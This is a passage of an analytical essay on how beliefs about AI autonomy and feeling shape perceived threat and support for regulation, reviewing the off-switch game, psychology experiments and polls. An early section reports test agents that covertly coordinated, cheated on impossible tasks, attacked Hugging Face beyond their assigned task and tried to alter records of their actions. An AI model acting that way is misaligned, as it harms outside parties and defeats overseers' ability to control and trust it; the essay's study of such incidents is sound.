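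But such a weight could also come from something other than compassion. LeCun's penalty would stop the robot too, even though the robot would feel nothing. People who argue that a machine without feelings is a reason to worry tend to leave out that it would also lack anger, jealousy and the desire for revenge.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) describe a robot that lets a person switch it off, though it feels no sympathy for her. They say that machines usually have an incentive to preserve themselves because they are pursuing a goal, not because of "a built-in instinct". Their remedy is a robot that aims to benefit the person but is unsure what would benefit her.

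Suppose the robot has a plan that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to her and a 40% chance of costing her 10. It has three options:

- It can carry out the plan at once, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- It can switch itself off, for a value of 0.
- It can propose the plan and let her decide. If she knows what is good for her, she will allow a good plan and switch the robot off before a bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

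Letting her decide is best, because the robot learns from whether she uses the off-switch. But this depends on her judgement. If she decides by tossing a coin, letting her decide is worth only half of 2, which is 1, and the robot does better to ignore her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off-switch.

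A robot has a reason to wait for a person, even a sensible one, only if it is uncertain of its plan and actually aims at her benefit. Critics such as Russell think the second condition is hard to ensure. Within those limits, the game shows that a machine can restrain itself without feelings, which refutes the hidden premise of the argument for worry.

### The attack on Hugging Face

When LeCun argued with Russell in 2019, he could fairly say that essentially no AI system was autonomous. By 2026, developers were running language models as agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. That July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

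OpenAI let outside investigators examine the records, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were taking a computer security test in which some tasks were impossible by mistake, and many of those given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. METR judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

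This is strong evidence against the conclusion that AI is safe unless someone misuses it. Neither OpenAI nor any criminal had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The agents worked out that breaking in might help them pass a test, much as Russell's robot works out that pressing a button will help it deliver coffee.

The attack also weakens one of Thorstad's reasons for doubting that machines will badly misunderstand their goals. He had asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a system can identify a limit without keeping to it, since METR found agents that recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway.

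LeCun's defenders could reply that the safeguards were faulty, like bad brakes on a car, and that better isolation would have prevented the attack. They may well be right, but OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents, so the case also shows that competent engineers can build safeguards that don't work.

None of this shows that the agents had an instinct. Wanting to pass the test is enough to explain the attack, and METR's account of their motive doesn't mention avoiding shutdown. Some of their behaviour fits poorly with a survival instinct. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that agents often volunteered for experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the group. Several of these agents ended their own runs early.

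Bees also die for their hives, so self-sacrifice doesn't rule out every kind of instinct. Bostrom's explanation seems to fit software better. He argued that a program that can easily copy itself doesn't need to preserve any particular copy, as long as something continues to pursue its goal.

That explanation is incomplete, because Cotra also found that agents often helped others when it did nothing for their own tasks. Perhaps they had picked up this habit in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Such a habit would be learned rather than instinctive, but it could be just as hard to get rid of. A machine without instincts could therefore still have tendencies that nobody intended.

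The findings about motive are less certain than those about what happened. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long records to study, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They inferred motives partly from the reasoning that the agents under investigation wrote down, and that reasoning may not always reflect what caused an action.

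To Cotra, the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This personal forecast assumes that agents will soon become considerably more capable and more deceptive. A reader can reject the forecast and still conclude that the argument for calm is wrong about misuse.

### What reasons do people give?

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalls that he expected his argument to start people thinking about how to design safe systems, but some audience members stood up, red in the face, to object. His nine-year-old nephew understood the argument and explained it to his friends. The story suggests that some people reject the idea of a self-protecting machine for reasons other than its difficulty. But people who attend lectures on AI and argue with the speaker are not typical of the public, and Omohundro was defending his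 own theory.

Readers who commented on Cotra's article gave a wider range of reasons. One asked why OpenAI had not run the test on machines with no internet connection. Another worried that within a decade nobody would be able to stop such systems. A third was most disturbed by the agents' attempts to alter the records of their actions, because this seemed to show a kind of awareness. A fourth thought the agents might just have been trying very hard to complete their task, which is close to Russell's view. None of the four mentioned instinct or compassion. They commented on a forum where people often discuss AI risk, so we can't infer from their reasons what most people think.

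The Sentience Institute's respondents judged power-seeking separately from feeling, so they apparently don't equate wanting power with having feelings. The novices who were frightened by ChatGPT's nonsensical answers saw autonomy rather than coldness in the errors. Their fear doesn't match the argument for worry, which begins with a lack of feeling.

A survey that only asks how dangerous AI is can't show why people answer as they do. Someone who answers "not very" may believe that AI has no wish to survive, that engineers can always unplug it, or that it isn't yet capable enough to do much harm. News of the July attack should worry someone who was relying on engineers to keep control, but someone who believes AI has no wish to survive might decide that the attack had nothing to do with survival and remain calm.

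Interviewers could learn more by describing a robot in the middle of a job and a person walking over to switch it off, then asking what the robot will do and why. "Nothing, because it doesn't care whether it's on" is the argument for not worrying. "It will stop the person, because it has no conscience" is the argument for worrying, and "It will stop the person, because it hasn't finished" is Russell's argument. Interviewers could then say that the robot has feelings and ask whether that changes the answer. This would be a simple version of the experiments in which researchers vary how they describe an AI's mind.

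## Which beliefs about AI minds make AI seem threatening?

People expect more harm from AI when they think it acts on its own. Machines that seem to feel unsettle people, but there is weaker evidence that people also see them as dangerous. How capable people think AI is also appears to matter, though researchers have seldom tested this separately from beliefs about whether it feels or acts on its own.

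Unease differs from threat, since someone can find a doll creepy without expecting it to hurt anyone. Psychologists also distinguish realistic threats to tangible things, such as jobs or lives, from symbolic threats to people's values or their sense of being unique.

### Early experiments with robots

In 1970 Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the robots look almost human and become unnerving. He called this dip in liking the "uncanny valley". Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, proposed that such robots unnerve people because a human-like face suggests that the robot can feel. They showed 120 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a 12-second video of either the face of a robot called Kaspar or only the wiring at its back. Those who saw the face were slightly more uneasy (1.77 against 1.32 on a scale from 1 to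 5) and credited the robot with more feeling.

The second experiment used written descriptions and no face. Forty-five people read about a supercomputer, and the researchers varied its described abilities. A computer that was only very powerful caused almost no unease, with an average of 1.22. The average was 1.36 for one that could plan ahead and act independently, and 3.27 for one that could feel hunger, fear and other emotions. In a third experiment, the pattern reversed for a human. A man who could not feel pain, pleasure or fear unsettled people more than a normal man or a man who could not plan.

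Gray and Wegner conclude that people are uneasy when something violates their expectations about who can feel. If they are right, people are comfortable with the popular picture of a clever, unfeeling machine, because it matches what they expect of a machine.

Their claim that planning doesn't unsettle anyone is less well supported. The planning computer scored 0.14 points higher than the ordinary one, or about 0.4 standard deviations. With about 15 people in each group, an experiment would detect a true difference of that size only about one time in five. Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) later ran four online experiments with descriptions of new robots. People found a robot that could plan and control itself eerier than one that was only a tool, and they found a robot with the ability to feel the eeriest of the three.

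Neither team's measure of unease shows whether people thought the machine was dangerous, since a computer that feels hunger might seem creepy but helpless. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016) asked more directly how much damage different robots could do to humans. People expected the most damage from androids, which look like real people, less from humanoid robots, which are roughly human-shaped, and least from mechanical-looking ones. The robots' appearance explained these ratings, not the mind people attributed to them. A second study suggested that androids seemed more damaging because they blurred the line between humans and robots.

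A robot's humanlike looks may matter mainly when it is also very capable. Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and Livingstone (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, showed people a video of either an android or a humanoid robot. When people heard that the robot could outperform humans at various physical and mental tasks, they found the android significantly more threatening than the humanoid robot. When they heard nothing about its ability, the two robots did not differ significantly. Perhaps people fear being replaced, and a machine that looks like a person and does the work better could replace them most completely. The study's comparisons are between the two robots, so they don't show how threatening ability is by itself.

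In 2017, Złotowski and colleagues tested how people react to robots described as autonomous. According to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026), this description made people see more threat to human safety and resources, and to human identity and uniqueness. It also made their attitudes to robots in general more negative and increased support for halting robotics research. But people who read that a robot is autonomous may also assume that it has feelings, so the experiment could not show which belief caused these reactions.

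### Corion the assistant

Pauketat and colleagues designed four experiments, with 2,702 US adults in total, to separate the two beliefs. They first asked other people what "autonomy" and "sentience" mean. People emphasised independence, free will and making one's own choices when describing autonomy. They emphasised pain, pleasure and moods when describing sentience, but they also included self-awareness, human-like intelligence and free will, so the everyday idea of sentience includes some autonomy.

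The experiments were about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. In Experiment 1, half the participants read that Corion has no autonomy. It cannot turn itself on, so when a breeze cools the room, it stays off until someone needs a calculation. The other half read that Corion "acts completely independently from others in the world". It turns itself on when it notices the breeze and decides to read about wind and heat instead of doing its maths.

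Experiment 2 varied sentience in the same way. One Corion takes intense pleasure in the breeze and stays content for a long time, while the other feels nothing.

Experiments 3 and 4 combined the descriptions, so that Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Every participant in all four experiments also read about a day at work when Corion's boss blames it for a mistake and makes it work overtime after its colleagues have stopped.

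Participants then rated three statements about harm from AI in general, such as that robots and AIs may harm future generations, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Many people already agreed with such statements before reading about any assistant. In a nationally representative 2021 survey, 65% of US adults thought AI may harm future generations, 69% that it may harm people in the United States, and 51% that it may harm them personally.

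Three further statements measured support for bans on advanced AI. The table gives the effects on both measures as Cohen's *d*. For Experiments 3 and 4, the values are estimates from the published *F* statistics, which compare the difference between groups with the variation within them. When two groups are about the same size,

*d* ≈ 2 × √*F* / √(number of participants).

For autonomy and perceived harm in Experiment 3, this gives 2 × √10.44 / √741 ≈ 0.24.

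| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy: harm | Sentience: harm | Autonomy: bans | Sentience: bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | not varied | 0.12 (not significant) | not varied |
| 2 | 256 | not varied | 0.32 | not varied | 0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | not significant | not significant | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | not significant | not significant | not significant |

Autonomy raised perceived harm every time the researchers varied it, but the effect was small. The three effect sizes average about 0.16, weighted by the number of participants. At that size, a randomly chosen person who read about an autonomous Corion would expect more harm than a randomly chosen person who did not about 55 times in 100. The effect was smallest in the largest experiment, where it only just reached significance. The average for sentience is below 0.08, even assuming both of its non-significant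 effects were increases.

These figures may understate how much autonomy frightens people, because a reader could find Corion alarming without changing their mind about AI in general, and the questions would not measure this. But the autonomous Corion also abandons its assigned work, so some of the effect may reflect disobedience. An assistant that set its own timetable but always finished the boss's calculations might worry people less.

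### Why did the effect of sentience disappear?

Describing Corion as sentient raised perceived harm in Experiment 2 but not in the two larger experiments that followed. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people in Experiment 2 inferred autonomy from sentience. The descriptions in that experiment didn't state whether Corion was autonomous, and participants who read that it had feelings rated its autonomy about 37 points higher on a 0–100 scale. In Experiments 3 and 4 everyone was told whether Corion was autonomous, which left much less to infer, and the effect of sentience on perceived autonomy fell from *d* = 1.64 to about 0.4.

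A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. In Experiment 1, the autonomy description raised perceived autonomy by 63 points and perceived harm by about 0.48 points. If harm rises in proportion, an increase of 37 points in perceived autonomy should raise it by

37 × (0.48 / 63) ≈ 0.28 points.

The actual increase in Experiment 2 was about 0.53, so inferred autonomy would account for roughly half. The rest may be due to sentience itself or to chance, since the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.93. The calculation also leaves out that the autonomy description in Experiment 1 made Corion seem about 30 points more sentient.

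The researchers considered two other explanations. One was that news about AI had changed by the time of Experiment 3, which took place after the release of ChatGPT. The other was that they had labelled the descriptions "autonomy" and "sentience", which may have clashed with participants' own ideas of what the words mean. In Experiment 4 they removed the labels, but sentience still had no significant effect on perceived harm, so the labels were probably not the cause.

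Corion's bad day at work may matter too. A reader who thinks Corion suffers may feel sorry for it, and sentience made people more inclined to say AIs deserve respect and fair treatment. Sympathy could offset some fear, or add to it if readers expect a mistreated machine to want revenge. Since everybody read the story, the experiments can't show which happened.

Pauketat and colleagues also pooled all four experiments and found that sentience had a larger average effect (*d* = 0.90) than autonomy (*d* = 0.70). These averages could mislead readers into thinking that sentience is more threatening, because they cover seven outcomes, including how much mind people saw in Corion and how they thought AIs should be treated. The largest effects were on people's beliefs about Corion's mind.

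### Support for bans

Autonomy had no significant effect on support for bans in any experiment. Sentience raised support in Experiment 2, lowered it in Experiment 3 and had no detectable effect in Experiment 4. Both significant results were close to the usual threshold, so at least one may well be due to chance.

The measure covers only bans on advanced AI, so beliefs about AI minds may still affect what rules people want. One of its three statements supports a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", which has little to do with an office assistant. Another supports a ban on developing sentient AI, although leaving it out made little difference to the results. Someone could read about the autonomous Corion, decide that such assistants need an off-switch and regular audits, and still oppose all three bans.

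The effect may also have been too small to detect. People who expected more harm from AI were more likely to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. If this link is entirely causal, and autonomy affects support for bans only by making AI seem harmful, the expected effect on bans in Experiment 4 would be about 0.11 × 0.58 ≈ 0.06. An experiment with 1,451 people would detect an effect that small only about one time in five, and detecting it reliably would take more than 8,000.

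The Corion experiments are good evidence that one short description doesn't greatly change support for bans, but only weak evidence against a small change. They don't show whether people would want other kinds of oversight.

### People against machines

The Corion experiments show what happens when researchers supply a belief, but not which beliefs people already hold. To find those, FrameWorks Institute, a US nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, interviewed 25 Americans for about two hours each in October 2020, according to its methods supplement, *Communicating about the Social Implications of AI*. The researchers chose a varied group, but 25 people are too few to estimate how common a view is.

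The main findings come from *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI*, a brief by Conklin, L’Hôte and colleagues (2021). Interviewees used "intelligence" in two senses. When they meant storing and retrieving information, they considered AI naturally superior, because a person can remember only so much while a computer can draw on the whole internet. When they meant sentience, which for them included creativity and emotion, they considered people irreplaceable. One participant thought a robot caring for a child was as unrealistic as "a dress made of water".

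In both senses, they were asking whether AI will replace people. Interviewees assumed that AI keeps getting better and concluded that it will eventually surpass humans. Conklin and colleagues think the same reasoning lies behind stories of robots taking over the world. Here the threat comes from ability, particularly ability that seems to grow without limit. But such stories came to mind less readily than products such as Alexa and Fitbit.

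Interviewees did not always find AI's ability threatening, and many welcomed the idea of AI that could watch for criminals, child abusers or disease. They regarded technology as objective and its makers as well-meaning, so when AI did harm they blamed a glitch or a "bad actor". This resembles the argument that AI, lacking instincts, is safe unless a person misuses it, though interviewees based their view on its supposed objectivity instead.

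FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a similar way of thinking, which it calls "AI versus humans". People who think this way see technology as opposed to humankind. They picture AI as much more independent of people than it is, which is again a belief about autonomy. They also worry that AI will take jobs and make people lazier, less intelligent and worse at relationships. The worries about laziness and relationships don't require a belief in AI's autonomy, since even a calculator, which has no goals, can make someone worse at arithmetic.

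### Telling people that AI is not conscious

The 2026 research tested ways of changing these beliefs. A methods supplement from FrameWorks Institute reports 8,255 participants in total, although the figures for each group add up to 8,253: 7,867 in three online survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, 250 in a pilot survey, 100 in short interviews and 36 in focus groups. In the survey experiments, people either read a short message for at least 30 seconds or saw no message, then rated statements about AI and policy.

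One recommended message describes AI as a computer program that finds patterns in large amounts of data but "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". Some participants in the interviews and focus groups had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. After reading that AI has no consciousness, they seemed reassured and began to talk about AI as a technology that people can control.

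The evidence for this is weaker than the total of 8,255 suggests. FrameWorks Institute calls several of its survey results preliminary. One is that defining AI as data processing made people more likely to reject the ideas that AI is always unbiased and is developing consciousness. Another is that readers of the "not conscious" definition were the most likely to say their understanding of AI had changed. FrameWorks doesn't call the calming effect preliminary, but that finding rests on conversations with far fewer people. None of the published survey questions is about whether AI might take over.

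It is also unclear which part of the message reassured people. All six messages in the August 2024 interviews contained the statement about consciousness, so no comparison group read a message without it. All six also described AI as a process for finding patterns, which makes it sound less capable and less independent. That description alone might have reassured people. People may also have changed their answers to suit the interviewer.

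The finding seems to conflict with the Corion experiments, in which Corion's feelings made no reliable difference to perceived harm. The conflict may come from what people mean by "conscious". In the pilot for those experiments, people counted free will as part of sentience, and one theme in the FrameWorks pilot survey was that AI is "a sentient, autonomous entity". Someone who hears that AI isn't conscious may conclude that it has no will of its own and stop worrying for that reason.

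Researchers could test this by telling people that an AI system is not conscious but sets its own goals. If the fear returned, autonomy would be the likelier cause. Experiment 3 came close to this test by describing Corion as autonomous but unfeeling. People who read that description tended to expect more harm than those who read that Corion was neither autonomous nor sentient, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

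FrameWorks Institute warns that telling people AI only processes data, without human awareness, may lead them to conclude that it also lacks human prejudice. Suppose a police force uses AI to decide where to send patrols, based on past arrests. If officers used to patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, they made more arrests there, so the program will send them back. A resident who has read that AI is not conscious might worry less about a robot uprising but trust the program more. The institute therefore recommends also explaining how people choose the data and design the system.

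Such explanations seem to change beliefs about autonomy a little. According to the FrameWorks Institute, two messages about human involvement reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans, one by about 4% and the other by about 6%, compared with no message. Only one of these results was clearly significant. Other attempts to change beliefs about AI by rewording have failed, including the use of human-like metaphors in Stone's news story. A message that works in a conversation may have little effect on people who skim it online.

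The FrameWorks Institute treats fear of an AI takeover as a misconception that distracts the public from bias and inequality. But Bostrom and Russell argue that a machine with a goal has a reason to resist human control, even if it lacks consciousness and a survival instinct. On their view, telling people that AI lacks these traits may be true and still reassure them for a bad reason. The institute wants to direct public attention to present harms, and its message can do that without giving people an accurate idea of future ones.

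### Ability, autonomy or feeling?

Autonomy is the best-supported predictor of perceived harm. It raised perceived harm in all three Corion experiments that varied it, and it increased perceived threat in the earlier robot study. The capacity to feel is the best predictor of unease. The effect of ability is hardest to judge, because Corion had the same skills in every version and the android study tested ability only together with appearance.

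The results on ability also conflict. Gray and Wegner's very powerful computer unsettled almost nobody. But Pauketat and colleagues cite work by Stein and colleagues in which people found a complex AI eerie whether or not it had a human-like body, but found a simple algorithm eerie only if it had one. Participants may have taken "powerful" to mean a faster version of a familiar machine, and "complex" to mean something that nobody fully understands. The interviews also suggest that people may be frightened less by what AI can do now than by the expectation that it will keep improving. A description of one machine at one point in time would not bring out that fear.

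The Corion results also partly conflict with a finding, cited by Pauketat and colleagues, that an AI that both thinks and feels is scarier than one that only thinks or only feels. Corion could always solve problems, so adding feelings should have made it scarier each time. This happened in Experiment 2 but not in Experiments 3 and 4. The results would fit together if people in the earlier research also took feelings as a sign of autonomy, but that is a guess.

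Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten found that a robot's appearance predicted perceived damage, but the mind people attributed to it did not. Their participants judged robots by how they looked, whereas participants who read about Corion were given no description of a body and had only the description of its mind to go by. Both findings could be right if people judge a machine by its body when they can see one and by its apparent independence when they can't. Autonomy would then matter more for chatbots than for robots.

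A better experiment would use eight descriptions of Corion, one for each combination of high or low ability, autonomy or no autonomy, and feeling or no feeling. Participants would judge how dangerous Corion is, then how dangerous AI is in general. About 1,200 participants would give a good chance of detecting a main effect as large as that of autonomy in the existing experiments, but testing combinations would require many more. Adding separate versions with quick hunches or an inborn urge to survive would test intuition and instinct, which none of the existing experiments varied. The autonomous Corion had its own goals, but its description did not present them as inborn.

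People commonly picture AI as capable and unfeeling, but that picture leaves open whether it acts on its own, so two people can share it and disagree about the danger. A woman who uses a chatbot for her tax return might well be frightened if it filed the return without asking her, but probably not if she learned that it knows more tax law than she thought or feels nothing about her refund.

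## Do beliefs about AI minds change support for oversight?

About two thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI, and beliefs about AI minds probably explain little of that support. Many people who want more rules use AI often or expect good things from it, so they can't all share the same alarming picture of AI. Beliefs about AI minds could still affect who wants oversight and how strongly. The studies that come closest to testing this measured how risky people think AI is and whom they trust.

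### How much oversight do people want?

In early October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Majorities of Democrats (74%), independents (56%) and Republicans (61%) wanted more. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,320 US adults in June and July, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said about the right amount and 8% said too much.

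The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found much the same in Georgia, where nearly seven in ten of 1,000 likely voters thought the US government should do more to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves.

People agree less about who should regulate AI. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to do it. But when Navigator Research let people pick the three bodies they would trust most, 48% picked independent experts and 33% picked a new federal agency. Apparently, many people who accept an agency when a pollster proposes one would choose something else from a list.

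In a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it too slow. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

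Few people want AI development to stop. In a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), people generally wanted to slow it down. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, which would be hard to do while slowing down unless China slowed down too.

People may want "human control" for reasons other than their beliefs about what machines are like. One person may picture a program that disobeys its owner, while another, like many who want a legal right to deal with a human, wants a bank employee to check a loan decision. Most people in the CBS survey worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others, which does not require a machine that acts independently.

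Support is high in Europe too, though the evidence is older. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) reports that 90% of respondents in a June 2023 German survey wanted legal requirements for AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites a European Union survey in which 84% said AI at work needs careful management, even though over 60% viewed AI and robots at work positively.

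### Why do optimists want rules too?

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and published their answers about regulation, grouped by how they expected AI to affect the country over the next ten years.

| Expected effect of AI | People | Too little regulation | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 84 | 43% | 53% | 4% |
| Somewhat positive | 154 | 47% | 46% | 8% |
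| Equally positive and negative | 420 | 57% | 36% | 6% |
| Somewhat negative | 264 | 79% | 14% | 6% |
| Very negative | 292 | 83% | 5% | 12% |

A large minority of people who expect very positive effects clearly think the government has done too little. The sample included only 84 such people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 57%.

Support for more regulation nearly doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, so people's expectations are strongly related to whether they want it. Expectations explain less of why overall support is so high. If everyone in the country answered like the people who expect good effects, about 45% would still say the government has done too little.

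A similar calculation limits how much a belief in AI feelings can explain. In the AIMS survey of late 2024, 17% of US adults said that sentient AI already exists. Suppose that all of them want more regulation. For the total to reach 68%, the share *s* among everyone else must satisfy

0.17 × 1 + 0.83 × *s* = 0.68, which gives *s* ≈ 0.61.

So even in this extreme case, most people who don't say that sentient AI exists want more regulation. The two figures come from different surveys more than a year apart, but the conclusion would still hold if either figure were off by several points.

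A more common belief could explain more of the support for regulation. If, hypothetically, 60% of people thought that AI acts on its own, and all of them wanted more regulation, only 20% of the rest would have to agree to produce the same majority. This is why the calculation rules out belief in sentience as the main reason for the majority, but not belief in autonomy.

People's feelings about AI also differ much more than their views on regulating it. In Navigator Research's poll, 40% of frequent AI users were more hopeful than anxious, and 26% were more anxious. Among people who seldom or never use AI, 11% were more hopeful and 58% were more anxious. Yet 62% of frequent users and 57% of people who said they love the technology wanted more regulation, compared with 66% of all Americans.

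Julie Durham, a 60-year-old Republican in Georgia, jokingly calls ChatGPT her boyfriend and uses it to plan a trip abroad. She told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the government and the companies should both be accountable, because the chatbot knows so much about her and the information goes somewhere else. Although she treats the chatbot as company, she wants rules because of what happens to her data, and she would want them whether or not she thought it had feelings.

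### Perceived risk and trust

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) investigated how supporters of regulation differ from opponents. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

Three statements were about slowing AI down through public campaigns or government regulation. Three others supported bans on general AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on developing sentience in machines. The average was 4.79 for slowing AI and 4.71 for bans, so people leaned towards supporting both.

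The researchers measured perceived risk by averaging agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States, and future generations. They also measured trust in governments to regulate AI, in AI companies, and in AI technologies such as chatbots and robots.

The table gives standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0.5 means that when a predictor is one standard deviation higher, and the other predictors stay the same, support is half a standard deviation higher. The analysis also controlled for age, gender, income, education, race, politics and exposure to AI.

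| Predictor | Slowing AI: trust only | Slowing AI: trust and risk | Bans: trust only | Bans: trust and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | not included | 0.49 | not included | 0.59 |

Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for both policies. If two people are alike except that one rates the risk one standard deviation (1.62 points) higher, the analysis predicts that this person will rate bans 0.59 standard deviations higher, or about 0.96 points (0.59 × 1.63).

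Demographic traits and exposure to AI explained only 6–8% of the variation in support. Adding trust raised this to 20–28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%. Adding perceived risk also shrank most of the trust coefficients by about half. One explanation is that people who trust AI oppose restrictions partly because they expect less harm from it.

On its own, trust in the government to regulate AI had almost no correlation with support for either policy. Among people with equal trust in companies and AI technologies, those who trusted the government more were more supportive of restrictions. But people who trust the government also tend to trust companies and chatbots, which is associated with less support, so the two tendencies roughly cancel out.

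About two thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI, but CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports widespread scepticism that government policy will work. Some people must therefore want regulation from a government they expect to do it badly.

The link between perceived risk and support may look stronger than it is, because a person who agrees with every statement would score high on both perceived risk and support for bans. Two statements about slowing AI help check for this habit, since one supports regulation that slows AI and the other opposes it. Average agreement was 4.90 with the supportive statement and 3.40 with the opposing one. If everyone had answered consistently, the second average would have been 8 − 4.90 = 3.10, so the habit probably had only a small effect.

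A more serious problem is that the survey can't show what causes what, as Bullock and colleagues acknowledge. Fear of harm may lead people to support a ban, but someone who already opposes AI for other reasons, such as its effect on artists, may also readily agree that it is dangerous.

If perceived risk does cause support, a rough estimate of the effect of beliefs about autonomy is possible. In the Corion experiments, where autonomy had no significant effect on support for bans, describing an assistant as autonomous raised perceived harm by about 0.16 standard deviations on average. This should raise support for slowing AI by

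0.16 × 0.49 ≈ 0.08 standard deviations.

If 68% of people want more regulation, a shift of that size would raise the figure to about 71%. An increase of about three points is smaller than the Annenberg survey's margin of error, so an ordinary poll would probably miss it. The estimate assumes that one short description changes beliefs as much as real experience does, but someone who sees an AI system act on its own might react far more strongly.

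### Does the survey measure beliefs about minds?

Bullock and colleagues' analysis does not include any beliefs about AI minds as predictors. A person may expect harm because AI seems to have goals of its own, or because a company might use it to spy on them. Trust in a chatbot could likewise come from thinking that it reasons well, that it has no selfish motives, or that its makers have tested it.

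The data for a better analysis may already exist. The survey matches the size and dates of one in which the Sentience Institute asked how far large language models have 14 mental capacities, and the data are public. Researchers could add those ratings to the analysis to see whether people who think AI seeks power are more supportive of slowing AI down. They could also check whether the link disappears after accounting for perceived risk, as it should if power-seeking matters only because it seems dangerous. This analysis would cover autonomy and feeling but not intuition or instinct.

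Average support was 4.82 for a global ban on developing sentience in machines, 4.66 for a ban on general AI smarter than humans, and 4.64 for a ban on the largest data centres. The differences are small, but people were apparently at least as willing to ban sentient machines as machines smarter than humans. They may support a ban on sentience without thinking that sentient machines would be dangerous, either because they find such machines unsettling or because they don't want anyone to create a machine that can suffer.

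Some newer polls ask about AI's mental abilities but don't connect the answers to policy. Weimer (2026), in *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*, reports that three quarters of Americans consider AI incapable of making ethical decisions. The figure doesn't show whether these people want more rules than the remaining quarter does. Their belief would be a good reason to want a person to review AI's decisions, but some of the others may want strict rules because they think AI could make ethical decisions and choose not to.

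### Fear of losing control in Germany

Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli analysed a survey for the German federal government that included a question closer to autonomy. Interviewers telephoned 1,506 people aged 14 and over, and about 70% agreed strongly or somewhat that they feared AI would become uncontrollable. Interviewers also asked whether there should be legal requirements for AI, and whether the European Union's planned AI rules were too strict, appropriate or not strict enough.

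The researchers used a Bayesian network, a diagram of arrows between variables with a table of probabilities for each variable. One arrow runs from fear of uncontrollable AI to opinions of the EU rules, and another from those opinions to support for legal requirements. The arrows show which answers help predict which others. They don't prove that one belief causes another, and the researchers ruled out some directions in advance.

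Cremaschi and colleagues report that fear of uncontrollable AI accounts for 87.7% of the variance in opinions of the EU rules but only 0.4% of the variance in support for legal requirements. The paper's own table shows a weaker link between fear and opinions of the rules than the 87.7% figure suggests. Among people who strongly agreed that they feared uncontrollable AI, 47.8% thought the rules were not strict enough, compared with 16.5% of those who strongly disagreed.

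Based on those percentages, fear accounts for only about 9% of the variation in whether people thought the rules were not strict enough. The 87.7% seems to describe variation in the network's predictions, not in people's answers. So fear is one of the better predictors in the survey, but it doesn't explain most of the disagreement between people.

The network also allows an estimate of how far fear changes support for having legal requirements at all. Support was 93.4% among people who thought the EU rules not strict enough, 92.2% among those who found them appropriate, 72.9% among those who found them too strict and 87.6% among those who didn't know. Combining these figures with the opinions of the most fearful people gives

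0.478 × 93.4% + 0.353 × 92.2% + 0.088 × 72.9% + 0.082 × 87.6% ≈ 91%.

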